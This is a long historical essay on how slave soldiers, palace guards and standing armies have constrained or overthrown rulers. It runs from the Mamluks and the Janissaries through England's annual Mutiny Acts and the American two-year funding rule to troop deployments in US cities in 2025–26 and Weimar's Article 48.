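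Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in Palestine on 3 September 1260, but he did not give the governorship of Aleppo to Baybars, one of the officers who had won the battle for him. Baybars and other disappointed officers murdered Qutuz on the way home. The other officers swore loyalty to Baybars only after he acknowledged their privileges as his peers, and he became sultan on 24 October.

The dynasty that bought these guards had lost everything to them within eleven years of al-Salih's death. For the Muslims of Egypt, the outcome was less clearly bad. The Mongols had sacked Baghdad in 1258, and the mamluks stopped them from reaching Cairo. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun wrote that God had rescued Islam by sending it these slaves, uncorrupted by city life. Petry points out that Ibn Khaldun expressed this view years before he took refuge in Egypt, so it was not gratitude for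 an appointment. The mamluks protected Egypt effectively, but they also took over its government and set their own pay.

The Mamluks never solved the problem that had killed Turanshah. Levanoni (2009), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, finds them ambiguous about both the rules of succession and the source of the ruler's power. Sons of mamluks could not normally take their fathers' places in the elite, so each sultan imported new men and promoted them at the expense of his predecessor's. This gave a sultan's guards good reason to fear his successor. Still, the regime lasted until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517.

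### Did slave armies shorten reigns?

The political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney looked for the effect of slave armies by comparing how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500 (*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, 2013). In the eighth century, their reigns were about equally long. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a Broadstreet essay on the study's reception, dates the divergence to the tenth century, so European kings were already lasting longer by 1100. They lasted longer partly because they were less likely to be overthrown.

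Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to the way rulers raised armies. Charlemagne, who ruled much of Western Europe around 800, could not collect enough tax to pay for an army, so he required landholders to supply troops. Small landowners avoided service by pooling their land with that of larger ones. Kings also needed mounted warriors, whose horses and armour were expensive, and often paid them in land. Kings came to depend on armed men with local power, who could bargain with them and limit what they did.

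A sultan who bought soldiers abroad did not need to bargain with local landowners. According to the paper, this prevented a productive contest between rulers and elites, and may explain why the Glorious Revolution, in which the English Parliament's allies replaced the king in 1688, happened in England and not Egypt. Limits on a ruler's power plausibly lead to longer reigns, because nobles who can win concessions have less reason to kill the king, and rivals have less to gain by taking his throne.

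Many social scientists have read the paper, but almost no historians have. Broadstreet explains that many medievalists reject the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions to be useful, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the relationship between lords and vassals that it describes. The Broadstreet essay defends the concept but concedes two errors of dating. Reliance on levies began long before Charlemagne, and charges by heavy cavalry became normal only in the late eleventh or early twelfth century. The essay treats both errors as quibbles, but the second is more serious, because if reigns began to diverge in the tenth century, cavalry charges that spread a hundred years later cannot have started the divergence.

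The two regions differed in their rules of succession as well as their armies. Where the eldest son inherits, a king may come to the throne young and face fewer brothers with an equal claim, so he may reign longer whatever kind of army he has. Mamluk Egypt had both slave soldiers and unsettled rules of succession, and comparing reign lengths cannot easily separate their effects. A long reign also does not show that anyone except the king was safe, since the barons who kept kings on their thrones lived off their peasants.

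### Foreign guards who stayed loyal

Some foreign guards were much more loyal. The Varangian Guard, which Byzantine emperors recruited from Scandinavia and Russia after 988 and later from England, mostly defended the reigning emperor. When imperial troops sacked Rome in 1527, 147 of the pope's 189 Swiss guards died covering his escape.

Foreign birth alone cannot explain whether guards stayed loyal. In 1081 the general Alexios Komnenos besieged Constantinople, where foreign units held different parts of the wall. His daughter Anna writes that an adviser told him not to approach the Varangians, because they treated loyalty to the emperor as an inheritance from their fathers. The adviser suggested trying the Germans instead, and they let the rebels in.

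The Varangians and the Swiss were volunteers who could take their savings home, so a new ruler who dismissed them did not ruin them. They also had less to gain from a coup. A couple of hundred Swiss could not have held Rome, and they could not sell the papacy because the cardinals chose the next pope. The Varangians served alongside larger Byzantine forces. Some Varangians did join the rising that overthrew Michael V in 1042. Still, a guard seems safer when it is small and its members have somewhere else to go.

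### How the Ottomans refined the design

The Ottoman sultans, whose state began in north-western Anatolia around 1300, also used slave soldiers but changed almost everything else about the system. In the fourteenth century they founded the Janissaries, an infantry corps whose members were legally the sultan's slaves, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The first recruits were mostly prisoners of war.

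The main innovation was the *devşirme*, a levy of children. Officials took boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans, and had them converted to Islam. The boys spent some years with Turkish families, learning the language and doing farm work, before they entered the barracks. The most promising went to the palace schools and could become ministers. The levy freed the sultan from dependence on foreign slave traders. But the boys came from his own Christian subjects, whom he was supposed to protect under Islamic law in return for a tax.

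Barracks life was meant to replace the family. Each unit ate from a common cauldron, its officers held titles taken from the kitchen, and overturning the cauldron became the signal for revolt. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Place of Soldiers in the Social Life of Istanbul* describes rigorous training, a strict hierarchy and a ban on marriage. Unmarried soldiers had no legitimate sons to find positions for. The rules also barred them from practicing a trade, so the sultan's wage was their only regular income.

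Besides the Janissaries, the sultan kept a household cavalry, the *sipahis*. *Irritable Istanbulites*, Urkmez's study of the Janissaries' place in city life, describes a sometimes deadly rivalry between the two forces. The cavalry served as a counterbalance to the Janissaries, though the two could also rebel together.

Janissaries served the house of Osman, not just the man who had bought them. This helped protect the dynasty, and no Janissary ever took the throne. Until the early seventeenth century a new sultan usually had his brothers killed, which left mutineers with few candidates to replace him. In 1512 the Janissaries helped Selim I force out his father, but Selim was a prince with an army. Later sultans let their brothers live, confined in the palace, which was more humane but gave rebels more candidates for the throne.

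### How the rules broke down

The ban on trade could last only while the Janissaries could live on their wages. In the 1580s the government cut the silver in its coins by nearly half. Soldiers who received the new money in 1589 marched on the palace, and Murad III gave them the heads of two officials they blamed. An EBSCO article links the revolt to the Janissaries' later demands for wages that kept up with inflation.

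The same thing happened in the 1650s, during a long war with Venice. Executed Today's *1826*, a history blog's article on the Janissaries, quotes the historian Caroline Finkel as saying that 1,000 of the official coins were worth less than 100 in the market. Having lost more than nine-tenths of their pay, the soldiers marched to the Hippodrome, the old racecourse near the palace, and demanded that the fourteen-year-old sultan, Mehmed IV, have those responsible killed.

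The corps also grew because the Ottomans needed more infantry with muskets to fight the Habsburgs. The number of Janissaries rose from about 13,600 in 1574 to 37,600 in 1609. İstanbul Tarihi describes growth from 101 units to 196. Historia Scripta, a popular history site, gives totals of 36,000 to 60,000 for the eighteenth century and estimates that only about 30 per cent went on campaign towards the end of the century. The larger corps cost more, which gave the treasury another reason to debase the coinage.

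Soldiers who could not live on their pay took up trades, and the authorities increasingly allowed them to marry. Married soldiers wanted their sons to join the corps, and it admitted them. TheCollector's *How the Janissaries Became the Most Powerful Force in Ottoman History* dates the end of the child levy to 1638, though officials held occasional levies after that. Free-born Muslims could now enrol, and many did for the pay and privileges.

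Janissaries had tax exemptions and the right to be punished by their own officers. Craftsmen joined the corps for these privileges while Janissaries joined the guilds, and in time the two groups became hard to tell apart. People bought and sold the tickets that entitled the holder to a Janissary's wage. In the provinces, some men claimed the status without being on the rolls, a practice that Yannis Spyropoulos and Aysel Yıldız call "pseudo-Janissarism" in a collection published by the research project JaNeT.

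By the eighteenth century many Janissaries had families, property and political allies in the city, all ties that slave recruitment was supposed to prevent. These ties developed through a series of steps, most of which made sense at the time because there was a war to fight or because soldiers could no longer feed themselves on their wages.

### Seven depositions

Of the fourteen sultans who reigned between 1622 and 1807, seven lost the throne in risings or under pressure from soldiers and their allies. Osman II was the first. After a disappointing war against Poland, the seventeen-year-old sultan announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, and the soldiers suspected that he meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria to replace them. They deposed him in May 1622, and his enemies strangled him in a fortress the same day. Mustafa I fell in 1623, Ibrahim in 1648, Mehmed IV in 1687, Mustafa II in 1703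 and Ahmed III in 1730. Patrona Halil, a Janissary who dealt in second-hand clothes, led the 1730 revolt.

Such a coalition of Janissaries and townspeople brought down Selim III in 1807. Selim had created the *Nizam-i Cedid*, or "New Order", an infantry force with European drill and uniforms. He paid for it from a separate treasury, funded partly by taxes on everyday goods such as coffee and tobacco. The Janissaries saw the new force as their replacement, and the townspeople had to pay the taxes that funded it.

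On 25 May 1807 auxiliary soldiers in the forts along the Bosphorus refused to wear the new uniform and killed an official sent to deal with them. They chose one of their own, Kabakçı Mustafa, as leader and marched on Istanbul. The New Order had enough men to resist, but the acting grand vizier, who sympathised with the rebels, kept them in their barracks. The grand vizier was on the Danube with the field army, fighting Russia.

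The rebels gathered at the Meat Square, near the Janissary barracks. In *Chasing Janissary Ghosts*, Sunar (2022) describes how Janissaries kept arriving from all over the city in groups of twenty or thirty, led by junior or middle-ranking officers. He thinks coffeehouses, workshops and ties between men from the same town had spread word of this and earlier revolts. Rebels also normally sent messengers and criers to the Grand Bazaar, whose shopkeepers had old connections with the corps.

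Selim disbanded the New Order on 28 May and surrendered several of his ministers to be killed, but it was too late to save him. The soldiers needed the clergy to make his deposition lawful, and the chief cleric, Ataullah Efendi, supported it. On 29 May Selim's cousin took the throne as Mustafa IV. Two days later the new government and the corps made a written agreement in which the Janissaries promised to stay out of affairs of state and the sultan promised not to punish them for what they had done.

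The agreement did not protect anyone for long. In July 1808 a provincial commander, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on the capital to restore Selim. Mustafa IV had Selim murdered and tried to kill his younger brother Mahmud, who escaped and took the throne as Mahmud II. After Alemdar revived military reform, he was killed in a Janissary rising that November. Sunar writes that Mahmud survived the rising by having Mustafa strangled, which left Mahmud as the only living male of the dynasty. The Janissaries had no one to replace him with, so they pressed him to father a son and barely hid that they wanted a replacement.

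### Whom did the corps protect?

Ottoman chroniclers generally portrayed Janissary revolts as the work of a greedy and decayed corps. Since the 1980s the historian Cemal Kafadar has questioned this view, arguing that Janissaries who worked as porters and shopkeepers shared the grievances of the commoners around them and often had real political aims. Baki Tezcan goes further in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), treating the corps as a way for commoners to enter politics and the depositions of sultans as signs that the monarchy had become limited.

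A research network led by Yannis Spyropoulos extends the argument to the provinces. Spyropoulos (2022) describes the Janissaries as a "privileged social group" made up of financial and political networks, not simply as soldiers. According to CORDIS's summary of the project, the corps gave various groups of provincial Muslims access to credit, commerce and imperial politics.

If Tezcan is right, the Janissaries had become something close to the local counterweight that Blaydes and Chaney think slave armies prevented. They could constrain the sultan only because the original plan to keep them as isolated slaves had failed. Isolated slaves would have had no reason to care about the price of bread or how much silver was in a shopkeeper's coins.

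The revolts over debased money are good evidence for this view, since anyone paid in those coins shared the soldiers' loss. The overthrow of Osman and Selim is weaker evidence, because both sultans had threatened to replace the corps and the soldiers were protecting their own jobs. But people acting from selfish motives can still provide a useful check on a ruler, as English barons did when they defended their privileges by forcing Magna Carta on King John in 1215.

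The commoners who revisionists say benefited from the corps were mostly Muslim men in towns, and the corps had little place for Christians or Jews once it stopped taking Christian boys. In Istanbul, Janissaries hung their unit's emblem on merchant ships and building sites and demanded payment from the owners. In Belgrade, renegade Janissaries killed the sultan's governor in 1801 and took over the province. Early in 1804 they murdered dozens of Serbian village leaders, and the survivors rebelled, at first in the sultan's name.

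The Janissaries protected some of the sultan's subjects from him, including the shopkeepers of Istanbul, while exploiting and then massacring his Serbian subjects. The corps limited his power mainly on behalf of its own members and the Muslim townsmen connected with them. This does not mean that an unchecked sultan would have treated everyone else better.

### The abolition of 1826

Mahmud II spent most of two decades preparing to destroy the Janissary corps. An EBSCO article describes how he brought the clergy into a new government department of religion, separating them from the Janissaries, and publicised the soldiers' misdeeds to turn the townspeople against them. According to Sunar, he also removed most of the middle-ranking officers who had taken part in earlier risings. These officers had brought their small groups to the Meat Square in 1807. The Greek revolt delayed him, and he acted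 when he thought Egyptian troops had suppressed it in southern Greece.

At the end of May 1826 the government announced plans to form a new drilled force from within the Janissary units. Senior clerics approved the plan and senior Janissary officers signed it. Executed Today reports that many historians suspect Mahmud of deliberately provoking a revolt. Sunar calls the announcement a calculated political move and says the Janissaries realised too late that they were surrounded, politically and legally.

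The Janissaries rebelled on the night of 14 June and gathered at the Meat Square as usual. This time the clergy stood with the sultan. When he brought out the banner of the Prophet and called on Muslims to join him, religious students and many townspeople did. The artillery stayed loyal and fired on the barracks, which burned. The revolt lasted less than a day, and in Sunar's account the final stand took no more than an hour. The news surprised even Mahmud's advisers, who had expected the corps to have much more support in the city.

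OnWar, a reference site on armed conflicts, reports estimates of 4,000 to 10,000 Janissary deaths that day, though most estimates are between 4,000 and 6,000. It also reports thousands more deaths elsewhere in the empire. The estimates for that day are high for an hour's fighting, so they may include men who died in the fire or were executed afterwards, and some may be exaggerated.

Official historians called the day the Auspicious Event. *Rethinking Vaka-i Hayriye (the Auspicious Event)* (2002), a thesis from Bilkent University in Ankara, criticizes modern writers for accepting the official version without question. That criticism applies most to the claim that the corps was worthless and universally hated, because the government needed people to believe this claim. The government had less reason to lie about how quickly it won, and Sunar, who sympathizes with Mahmud's victims, also accepts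 that the victory was quick.

Mahmud did not believe he was safe, so he made his ministers live in tents inside the palace for more than two months and kept two cannon ready at the main gate. The Janissaries had also policed Istanbul, so residents had to mount a night watch for two weeks until new troops took over. Martial law lasted for months.

In October informers reported a plot to revive the corps. A dervish who sold pipe bowls had been repeating his master's prophecy that 12,000 armed men would arrive from Mecca, and some soldiers in the new army had begun to plan a rising. The soldiers talked of winning over the artillery, but a gunners' driver told one of them that his corps would turn its cannon on the rebels. Of twenty-nine people accused, the authorities sentenced eighteen to death and exiled four. One died under torture, one poisoned himself in prison and five were found not guilty.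 The government expelled about 800 others from the city and exiled the two soldiers who had exposed the plot. Janissary officers who had helped Mahmud in June also went into exile.

Sunar finds no serious threat in this plot or in those that officials claimed to uncover over the next four years. Ministers and governors exaggerated the threats because the sultan punished negligence and rewarded zeal. Anyone who criticised the new order risked exile or death, whereas before 1826 a critic might have had the support of a Janissary unit.

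The artisans had disobeyed their sultan before, but their guilds no longer had armed men in them. When the grand vizier ordered them to accompany the army in 1828, they objected that they were already paying higher taxes to support the new troops. The next year they ignored an order to raise a relief force against the Russians, who had crossed the Balkans. The government responded with a series of executions, and some of those executed were artisans.

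The new army did not remain a reliable guard for the dynasty either. In May 1876, ministers and senior officers surrounded the palace with troops and, with a ruling from the chief cleric, deposed Sultan Abdülaziz, Mahmud's son.

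## Armies kept by short-term laws in England and America since 1647

In 1647 the English Parliament tried to disband an army it had created, and the army refused to go. After 1688 Parliament controlled the army by making it legal for only about a year at a time. This was less violent than the method of Mahmud II, who got rid of the Janissaries by firing cannon at their barracks.

### Parliament and the New Model Army

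Parliament raised the New Model Army in 1645 to fight Charles I. Under that year's Self-Denying Ordinance, members of both Houses gave up their military commands. This removed some unsuccessful aristocratic generals and kept politicians away from the troops. Parliament made an exception for Oliver Cromwell, its best cavalry commander, and kept extending it.

Parliament's army had won the civil war by the summer of 1646. The next spring, a majority in Parliament wanted to send some regiments to Ireland and disband most of the others. Parliament owed the infantry about eighteen weeks' pay and the cavalry about forty-three, but offered only six weeks' pay, then eight. When soldiers organised a petition, Parliament threatened to treat its promoters as enemies of the state. The regiments elected representatives, and in June 1647 a junior officer, George Joyce, took the king out of Parliament's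 custody with about 500 horsemen. Later that month the army declared that it was "not a mere mercenary army" and that Parliament itself had called on it to defend the people's rights. This gave its soldiers a reason to disobey Parliament on the people's behalf, and in August they marched into London.

After a second civil war in 1648, the army wanted to put Charles I on trial, but most members of the Commons wanted to keep negotiating with him. On 6 December Colonel Thomas Pride stood at the door of the chamber with soldiers and a list of names. In the purge that followed, the army arrested about 45 members and kept out more than 180 others. The remaining members, known as the Rump, set up the court that condemned Charles to death. On 20 April 1653 Cromwell, by then the army's commander, used musketeers to clear out the Rump as well. By the end of the year he was ruling as Lord Protector.

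Like Osman II, Parliament had alarmed its soldiers before it had another force to protect it. It tried to use the London militia against the army in 1647, but the militia gave way. The danger from the army ended only in 1660, after General George Monck marched south with regiments from Scotland. A new Parliament restored the monarchy, then raised taxes to pay the soldiers what they were owed and sent nearly all of them home.

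### Consent for a year at a time

James II, who came to the throne in 1685, roughly doubled the peacetime army and gave commissions to Catholics, whom the law barred from holding them. When his son-in-law William of Orange invaded in November 1688, several of James's senior officers changed sides and James fled. Parliament now had reason to fear an army that obeyed the king as well as one that pursued its own politics. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to raise or keep a standing army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

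The time limit came from the Mutiny Act, not from that clause. Parliament passed the Act in April 1689 after a Scottish regiment at Ipswich declared for James and set off for home. Officers had no lawful power to execute soldiers by court martial in peacetime, so they had little to threaten mutineers with. The Act let courts martial impose death for mutiny and desertion, but only until 10 November. Parliament then passed a long series of similar Acts, usually lasting a year. The Commons also voted the army's pay annually. A king who tried to rule without Parliament would soon have been unable to punish his soldiers lawfully or afford their pay.

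According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2024* (2024), soldiers would still owe allegiance to the king if the Act lapsed, but commanding officers and the Court Martial would have no power to punish them for disobeying a lawful command or for any other misconduct.

Short-term army laws are a stronger check on a king who quarrels with Parliament than on an army that does. A lapse in the law would cripple a ruler whose soldiers would rather be at home. It would do little to stop a general whose soldiers want to follow him, because they would still have their weapons. Cromwell's musketeers cleared the Commons without needing the threat of a court martial.

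There are two exceptions to the memorandum's claim that all legislation on military discipline has been subject to annual renewal since 1688. Parliament let the Mutiny Act lapse from 1698 to 1702, after a peace with France, and the much smaller army that remained neither dissolved nor rebelled. The navy had a permanent disciplinary code from 1661 and came under the renewal system only in 1971. The navy also never seized power, though a fleet is poorly suited to occupying a capital.

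### The renewal of 2026

Since the 1950s Parliament has passed a full Act every five years and renewed it in between with annual orders, which both Houses must approve. The *Armed Forces Act 2021* allowed these orders to extend the current law, the Armed Forces Act 2006, no further than the end of 2026. Because the 2021 Act became law on 15 December 2021, the last order expires on 14 December 2026.

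The House of Commons approved that order without a vote in July 2025, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Approve* (2025). In the debate, the opposition's Mark Francois read out the consequences of a lapse and promised his party's support, but he spent much of his speech on whether veterans of Northern Ireland should face further investigation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the Lords, Lord Lancaster, a former defence minister, recalled that the department had sometimes run out of time to include provisions it wanted in earlier renewals. His remarks, in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025), suggest that the deadline still puts pressure on the government, mainly on its lawyers.

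The government introduced the next five-year bill in January 2026. It would allow annual renewals until the end of 2031, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). It would also loosen an older control, under which Parliament approves a maximum size for each service every year. The bill would remove the duty to report certain separate figures for the reserves and the regular air force, leaving a single total per service. The ministry says this will let it use its people more flexibly.

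In October the Lords defeated the government on the bill by 259 votes to 173. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that the dispute was over the standard of single accommodation for personnel. The Commons sent the bill back with changes in late November, and the Lords took it up again on 1 December. The official record, UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026), listed no royal assent as of 2 December, twelve days before the old law was due to expire.

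The deadline obliged ministers to bring in a bill, and their opponents used it to ask for better housing, but nobody in this dispute wanted the army to dissolve. A modern British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so the ministers who direct the army also lead the House that consents to it. In 1689 the king and Parliament were much more likely to disagree.

### Newburgh and the two-year limit

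American politicians knew the story of Cromwell, and in 1783 some feared it would be repeated. The Continental Army, camped near Newburgh in New York, had nearly won the war of independence, but Congress had no power to tax and owed its officers years of pay and a promised pension. In March an anonymous letter urged the officers to keep their arms if peace came before Congress met their demands, and to withdraw to the wilderness and leave Congress undefended if the war went on.

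George Washington, their commander, called a meeting and spoke against the letter. Then he took out spectacles, which few of the officers had seen him wear, and said that he had grown grey and almost blind in his country's service. Some wept, and the officers declared their confidence in Congress. The historian Richard Kohn argued in 1970 that a few officers had planned a coup, which other historians have disputed. Congress later gave the officers five years' full pay in place of the pension. That June, several hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting. Pennsylvania's government declined to call out its militia, so Congress left town.

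The Constitution of 1787 lets Congress raise armies but forbids it to appropriate money for them for more than two years at a time. The House of Representatives is elected every two years, so each new House must decide whether to keep paying for the army. The navy has no such limit. The rule covers only money, and American military discipline now rests on a permanent code. The solicitor general, Henry Hoyt, narrowed the rule in 1904 by advising that it did not apply to the weapons and equipment an army uses.

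Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended these arrangements in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays. In *Federalist 8* Hamilton argued that disunited states would arm against one another until each had a standing army, as the countries of continental Europe did. Britain had escaped this because it was an island with a strong navy. In *Federalist 26* he argued that the two-year limit would make Congress vote on the army in front of the electorate, and that the party out of power would always be willing to raise the alarm. An army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so the president and successive Congresses would have to keep up a conspiracy through several elections.

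In *Federalist 46*, Madison calculated that a country could support a standing army of at most one per cent of its population, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 men. The states could oppose them with a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens under local officers, at least sixteen militiamen for every soldier.

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, were not reassured. One, writing as Brutus, pointed out that the army that had freed Britain from a tyrannical king then helped Cromwell take away the people's liberty. He thought Newburgh had ended well because of Washington's character, which the country could not count on next time. He wanted to ban peacetime armies, apart from small garrisons, unless two-thirds of both houses agreed. Another, the Federal Farmer, doubted that an army would have much trouble getting its money renewed. He warned that if Congress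 did refuse, the army "will be left to take care of itself".

As the Federal Farmer predicted, Congress has kept renewing the army's funding, and after 1945 it funded a very large army. Madison expected the state militias to resist a federal army, but the states neglected them during the nineteenth century, and from 1903 Congress turned them into the National Guard, which the federal government largely funds and equips. Governors ordinarily command the Guard, but its members also belong to a federal reserve, so the president can take command of them and make them part of the federal army.

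### Did the rules prevent coups?

No army has overthrown the government in Britain since 1689 or in the United States since 1789. That is a much better record than Rome's or the Ottomans', but Britain and the United States had other advantages besides short-term army laws.

Hamilton himself noted one safeguard against a coup, which is that a state that relies on its navy can keep a small army. Much of Britain's army was also overseas, and for most of the nineteenth century the American army was tiny and scattered along the frontier. Until 1871, British officers mostly bought their commissions and came from the same families that filled Parliament, so a coup would have meant overthrowing their relatives. Professional norms probably helped prevent coups too, but they don't explain the early decades well, when neither country had much of a professional officer corps.

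The effect of party competition is harder to separate from that of the rules. A party that expects to win the next election has little reason to invite a general to intervene. But Hamilton counted on party rivalry to make the two-year vote effective, so rivalry may be part of how the vote works.

British officers forced their government to back down in 1914. Ministers were preparing to give Ireland its own parliament over the objections of Protestants in Ulster, and about sixty cavalry officers at the Curragh camp said they would rather be dismissed than march north. Their commander, Hubert Gough, obtained a written promise that the army would not have to crush opposition to the policy. The prime minister disowned the promise, but the government could no longer rely on using the army in Ulster, so the officers had in effect extracted a veto. The annual Army Act was in force throughout. Conservative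 leaders had considered amending its renewal in the Lords to bar the use of troops in Ulster, but they dropped the idea.

Spain had a similar rule with very different results. Its constitutions of 1845 and 1876 required parliament to fix the size of the permanent forces every year. Generals led successful risings in 1854 and 1868, and another general took power in 1923.

Chile's Congress let such a law lapse, and civil war followed. Under the constitution of 1833, laws fixing the size of the armed forces could run for no more than eighteen months. Congress had long been quarreling with President José Manuel Balmaceda over his choice of ministers, and it did not pass the budget or the forces law for 1891. Balmaceda announced in January that he would carry on with the previous year's budget. Most of the navy sided with Congress and most of the army with the president. Congress won the war that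 August, after thousands of deaths.

When the law authorizing an army expires, everyone can see that the army has become unlawful, which may help officers and officials refuse orders together. In Chile this was clear, but most of the army still obeyed the president. The Chilean Congress won because it had a fleet, a case of counterbalancing. In Britain and America, the renewal rules probably made it harder for a ruler to build an army against the legislature's will, but there is little evidence that they stopped officers from seizing power.

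### Soldiers as police

Short-term laws offer even less protection when the legislature is content with what the army is doing. In 1819 magistrates in Manchester sent cavalry into a peaceful crowd that had gathered to demand parliamentary reform, and at least fifteen people died. The government congratulated the magistrates, and Parliament renewed the Mutiny Act as usual. Manchester had no member of Parliament and few of the demonstrators had a vote, so the people the soldiers attacked had almost no say in the renewal. In 1972 paratroopers shot thirteen people dead at a civil rights march in Derry, again while a valid Act was in force.

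Congress once cut off the army's funding over its use at home. In 1877 House Democrats objected to troops supporting Republican state governments in the South. They attached restrictions to the army's funding, the Senate rejected the restrictions, and the army went without pay from July to November. The soldiers stayed at their posts, and President Hayes sent some of them against striking railway workers that summer. A president may also find other money. When annual funding lapsed in October 2025, the Pentagon paid its troops on Donald Trump's orders with about $8 billion in unspent research funds.

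The quarrel of 1877 led Congress to attach the Posse Comitatus Act to the next army funding law, in 1878. A *posse comitatus* is the body of citizens that a sheriff can summon to help enforce the law. The Act makes it a crime to use the army as a posse, or otherwise to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. Congress has since extended the Act to the other services. It does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command.

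The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws passed between 1792 and 1871. It lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president may also send them without a request when unlawful resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state fails to protect people's constitutional rights. Eisenhower used these powers in 1957 to have troops escort black pupils into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, against the governor's wishes.

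The original 1792 Act let the president call out the militia to enforce the law only after a federal judge certified that resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals. The Act expired after about two years. Congress removed the certificate requirement and the expiry date in 1795. Since then, the power to use the army against citizens has continued without renewal, even though the army's funding must be renewed regularly.

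### Troops in American cities, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles turned violent in places. Trump took 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections and sent about 700 marines. He relied on a little-used law rather than the Insurrection Act. It lets a president call up the Guard against a rebellion or the danger of one, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The administration said that the troops were protecting federal staff and buildings and that courts could not review the president's decision.

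California sued, arguing that the conditions for the call-up did not exist. The trial judge, Charles Breyer, ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom, but three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put his order on hold. They required courts to show the president great deference, and another panel relied on that standard to allow a deployment in Portland, Oregon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The Portland decision rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. Breyer also ruled that September that the troops in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police work, but the appeals court suspended that ruling too.

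The administration's position weakened on 23 December 2025, when the Supreme Court refused to let a similar deployment in Illinois go ahead while the case continued. The dispute was about the meaning of "regular forces". The administration read the term as civilian officers such as immigration agents, who were plainly struggling. The Court thought it probably meant the professional military. On that reading, a president must show that the military could not execute the laws, a test that makes sense only where he may lawfully use the military for that purpose. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids this, so he would generally need another power, such as the Insurrection Act, to call up the Guard on this ground.

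On 23 October 2026, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges who had let the Los Angeles deployment continue ruled it unlawful. According to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, they applied the Supreme Court's reading and found that scattered attacks during protests were not an organised uprising. They also held that Trump had taken a power that belongs to Congress and had violated California's rights as a state. The administration had asked to drop its appeal, but the judges refused because it could then have avoided a binding precedent and made the same arguments again. The third judge, Mark Bennett, dissented because he thought the court should not have decided a case that the administration wanted to abandon, according to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

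Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, calls the ruling an important decision on whether judges may review a president's use of emergency powers to police the country with soldiers. It came ten months after the federalised troops in Los Angeles were ordered to leave, in December 2025, after six months there. Presidents can still invoke the Insurrection Act, which is worded more broadly and under which judges have long deferred to the president.

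The administration has found other ways around the Posse Comitatus Act. *posse comitatus*, a collection of critical Techdirt posts by Cushing and Masnick, describes how the administration declared large areas around military bases near the Mexican border "national defense areas", where soldiers can detain people as intruders on military land. A Justice Department memo that became public in September 2026 defends military arrests of migrants as lawful.

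Washington, D.C., has no governor to object, and the president commands its Guard directly. Trump sent troops there in August 2025, saying they would fight crime, which was already falling. The city argues that the deployment illegally uses soldiers for law enforcement and overrides its limited self-government. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court suspended her ruling that December. The appeals court thought Trump might succeed in arguing that he has a unique power over the Guard in the capital, and it found that the city had identified no continuing injury to its legal interests.

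Appeals judges opened a hearing on 14 October 2026 by asking the Trump administration's lawyer whether the president's power to call up the National Guard in Washington had any limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). Nearly 3,000 troops were still in the city, down from a summer peak of about 5,000. The administration has extended their deployment through January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

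## Emergency powers from Article 48 to South Korea's martial law

The Insurrection Act gives American presidents an emergency power with no expiry date. The Roman Republic gave its emergency commander, the dictator, wider power for a much shorter time. At the senate's request, a consul named him for a single task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and he had to leave office when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. In 82 BC Sulla captured Rome with his own army and became dictator under a new law that set no end date. He posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rewrote the constitution and eventually resigned. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, later for a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. Senators killed him within weeks. The six-month limit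 had worked while dictators led citizen armies that expected to go home, but the soldiers of Sulla and Caesar relied on their commanders for land and money.

After the First World War, Germany's centre parties hoped for a form of emergency power that *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years* (Stibbe, 2024) compares to the short dictatorships of the Roman Republic. Article 48 of the Weimar Republic's 1919 constitution gave this power to the president.

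### Article 48 clause by clause

Article 48 replaced a Prussian law of 1851. Under that law, generals stationed inside Germany had controlled policing and censorship throughout the First World War and answered only to the Kaiser. Hugo Preuss, the liberal lawyer who drafted most of the constitution, wanted a more modern law. Voters elected the new president to a seven-year term, and each of his orders needed the signature of the chancellor or another minister. But the president also appointed and dismissed the chancellor, so the signature was a weak check.

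The first paragraph of Article 48 allowed the president to use armed force against any German federal state that failed in its legal duties.

The second paragraph contained the main power. It applied "if public security and order are seriously disturbed or endangered", in the translation from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. The president could then take whatever measures were necessary to restore security and order, with the army's help if needed. He judged for himself whether the danger was serious enough. The text did not mention making laws or setting taxes, but governments were using it for both by the early 1920s, and most lawyers came to accept this. The president could also "temporarily" suspend seven rights, with no maximum period: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association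 and property.

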